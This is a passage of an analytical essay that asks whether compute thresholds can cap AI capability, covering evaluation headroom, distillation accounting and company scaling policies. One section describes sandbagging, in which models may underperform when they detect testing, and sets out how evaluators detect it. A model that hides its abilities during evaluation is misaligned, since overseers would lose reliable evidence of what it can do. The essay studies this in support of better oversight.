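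Frequent re-testing would help, and it need not take many resources. Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing which models to test gives nearly the same ceilings with about a fifth of the testing, and on some tasks a twentieth. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adjusting the cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would use broad tests of ability, so the warning could come from harmless progress, and would add a substantial safety margin because evaluations are imprecise. Both methods react only after somebody has trained the better model, so lowering the cap would come too late if the model's advantage were already large enough to be dangerous.

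### The tasks have headroom and match the feared ability

Evaluators need a test on which some models above the cap clearly exceed S and models below it do not. A test on which every model scores zero may be impossible or broken, and one on which small models already score 95 per cent leaves little room to measure improvement. MATH Level 5 no longer qualifies because the ceiling for models with only 13 billion parameters has reached 94 per cent.

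Finding a test that matches what people fear is harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, named one such ability: significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can't test that directly, so they have to use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work. A budget that limits how well a model does on the substitutes may not limit the real ability.

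Another approach is to test for an easier ability that the dangerous one requires. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at those presumably can't replace a researcher. But this argument works only while models fail the easier test, and only if the dangerous ability requires the skills being tested. A small model might be good at finding one kind of security hole and poor at most other programming, so a general programming test could miss that ability.

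Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. One of its criteria for automated AI research is now a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which no test of a single model can measure. If a company with full access to its own models cannot specify T, treaty negotiators will probably struggle to do so too.

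Showing that a budget limits performance on one task also doesn't show that it limits performance on others. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer caps on compute to tests for dangerous abilities partly because such tests miss failures that nobody has thought of. That is a fair criticism, but tests can miss such failures just as easily in the models that a cap permits.

### Models did not underperform because they recognised the test

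A model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test, which would make its score a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere. Heim and Koessler note that companies as well as models could engage in sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Under a cap, developers would have an interest in low scores, which would help show that the permitted models are harmless. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

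Evaluators can look for this by presenting the same tasks as ordinary work and comparing the scores. They can also fine-tune the model on correct solutions. If a few examples make the score jump, the model probably had the ability all along, whatever the reason for the low score. Evaluators can practise on password-locked models, where they already know which abilities are hidden. Fine-tuning is least useful for tasks so hard that evaluators have no correct solutions to train on, which include some of the most worrying tasks. Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult in any case, as Heim and Koessler stress.

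### Borrowed compute is in the count

Evaluators have to count training compute the same way the law does. In the earlier example, including the teacher's compute multiplied the total for the 8-billion-parameter student by 80. If the law leaves out the teacher's compute, evaluators need to include the best distilled models in their sample, because developers under the cap may legally make them. If the law includes it, the claim that the budget limits capability is easier to defend, but the authorities have to trace where each model's training text came from.

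Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe its effect and that fine-tuning usually adds little to the total. A model may also be fine-tuned many times, often by other companies, so recounting each time would be burdensome. These are good reasons if the count only decides which models deserve a closer look, but a limit also has to hold for the models those companies produce by fine-tuning.

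A new model can also benefit from compute used by the developer's earlier models. Ruiloba Portilla examines a process described by Ord, in which a model uses a lot of inference compute on hard problems and a new model of similar size trains on the answers. The new model can then give answers of that quality with less compute, so the developer can repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether companies do this with language models, but he takes the idea seriously because the cost of generating high-quality reasoning is falling quickly.

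Generating 100 billion tokens with the 91-billion-parameter model takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and training a successor on them takes another 5.5 × 10^22 if the successor starts from the old parameters. One round uses 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would ban post-training. If the authorities counted each round separately, a developer could complete ten rounds and use 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP without breaking the rule. A reliable count has to include the compute used in every round that led to a model.

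### How developers decided when to test again

AI companies have used compute more modestly, to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to need testing. They measured effective compute, which combines the size of the training budget with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles the budget and finds a method that halves the compute needed for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

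Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met this standard if its performance on automated tests in risky areas corresponded to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements by elapsed time because it had no more precise method.

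OpenAI set a smaller step between tests in its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, where it promised to test its leading models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities before testing it, and test it with and without its safeguards.

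If training budgets grow fourfold a year and better methods make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. OpenAI's twofold step for testing would then be reached every 3.3 months and Anthropic's fourfold step every 6.7 months, close to Anthropic's six-month rule. Under a fixed cap on training compute, only better methods would raise effective compute. If they kept improving threefold a year, a fourfold step would take 15 months, so the six-month rule would determine when Anthropic tests.

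These rules rest on the assumption that a model slightly beyond one already tested will be only slightly more capable, which is much weaker than the assumption behind a ceiling. On the scale from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, quadrupling compute adds about 0.23 units, a little over a fifth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and doubling it adds half as much. A particular ability could still jump within such a step, but the developer would test again soon afterwards.

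A rule of this kind also depends on somebody checking whether the step has occurred. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely", and wanted a plain commitment to a full assessment every six months. Someone defending the policy replied that it already contained that commitment.

More recent policies put more weight on reports and arguments. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of the models' own limitations. OpenAI expected stronger models to need more planning and safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company writes Capabilities Reports to assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that it plans more detailed reports on safeguards.

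In its 2026 policy, Anthropic replaced the fixed safety levels in its industry-wide recommendations with a demand for strong arguments that the risks are low. The company publishes Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. Since April 2026, it has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

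### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that governments should use compute in a similar way, as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions could apply from the start, but the developer could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

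Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model or its data. A high threshold also mostly affects developers who can afford the paperwork. Capability tests are closer to the risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute. Companies have the data to estimate it for their own models, but outsiders would have to agree on a test, get access to the model and learn methods the company wants to keep secret.

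Other laws already use thresholds to decide where to look first. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is a sensible way to set priorities, even though a smaller platform could do serious harm and some large ones may be harmless.

Trusting a compute threshold as a filter takes much less evidence than trusting it as a limit. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and 50 models are above the threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones. The threshold is an excellent filter, because a regulator who examines those 50 finds 90 per cent of the dangerous models by looking at 5 per cent of the total. It still fails as a limit, because one dangerous model is below it.

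A budget used as a limit also has to come down as methods improve, whereas one used as a filter might go up or down. Heim and Koessler give several reasons to raise a filter: regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, society may get better at defending itself, or cheaper chips may bring too many small developers under the rules. They also consider a threshold that stays one order of magnitude below the largest existing model. Every record-breaking training run would then raise the threshold for everyone else, which is reasonable for choosing what to inspect but would make no sense for a ban.

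Heim and Koessler's general rule is that a crude measure should trigger requirements that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP goes against both parts of the rule. Its supporters make the serious counterargument that tests come after training, when it may be too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute caps partly because caps let governments act before a model becomes uncontrollable.

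That reply justifies caution about models above the cap. A supporter of the ban only has to show that the risk is too high to take, not that all of those models are dangerous. But the reply doesn't show that models below the cap are safe. MIRI's plan depends most heavily on the claim for C = 10^22, since nobody would monitor smaller runs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $7,000, so governments could afford to test the claim thoroughly, with contests as well as random samples.
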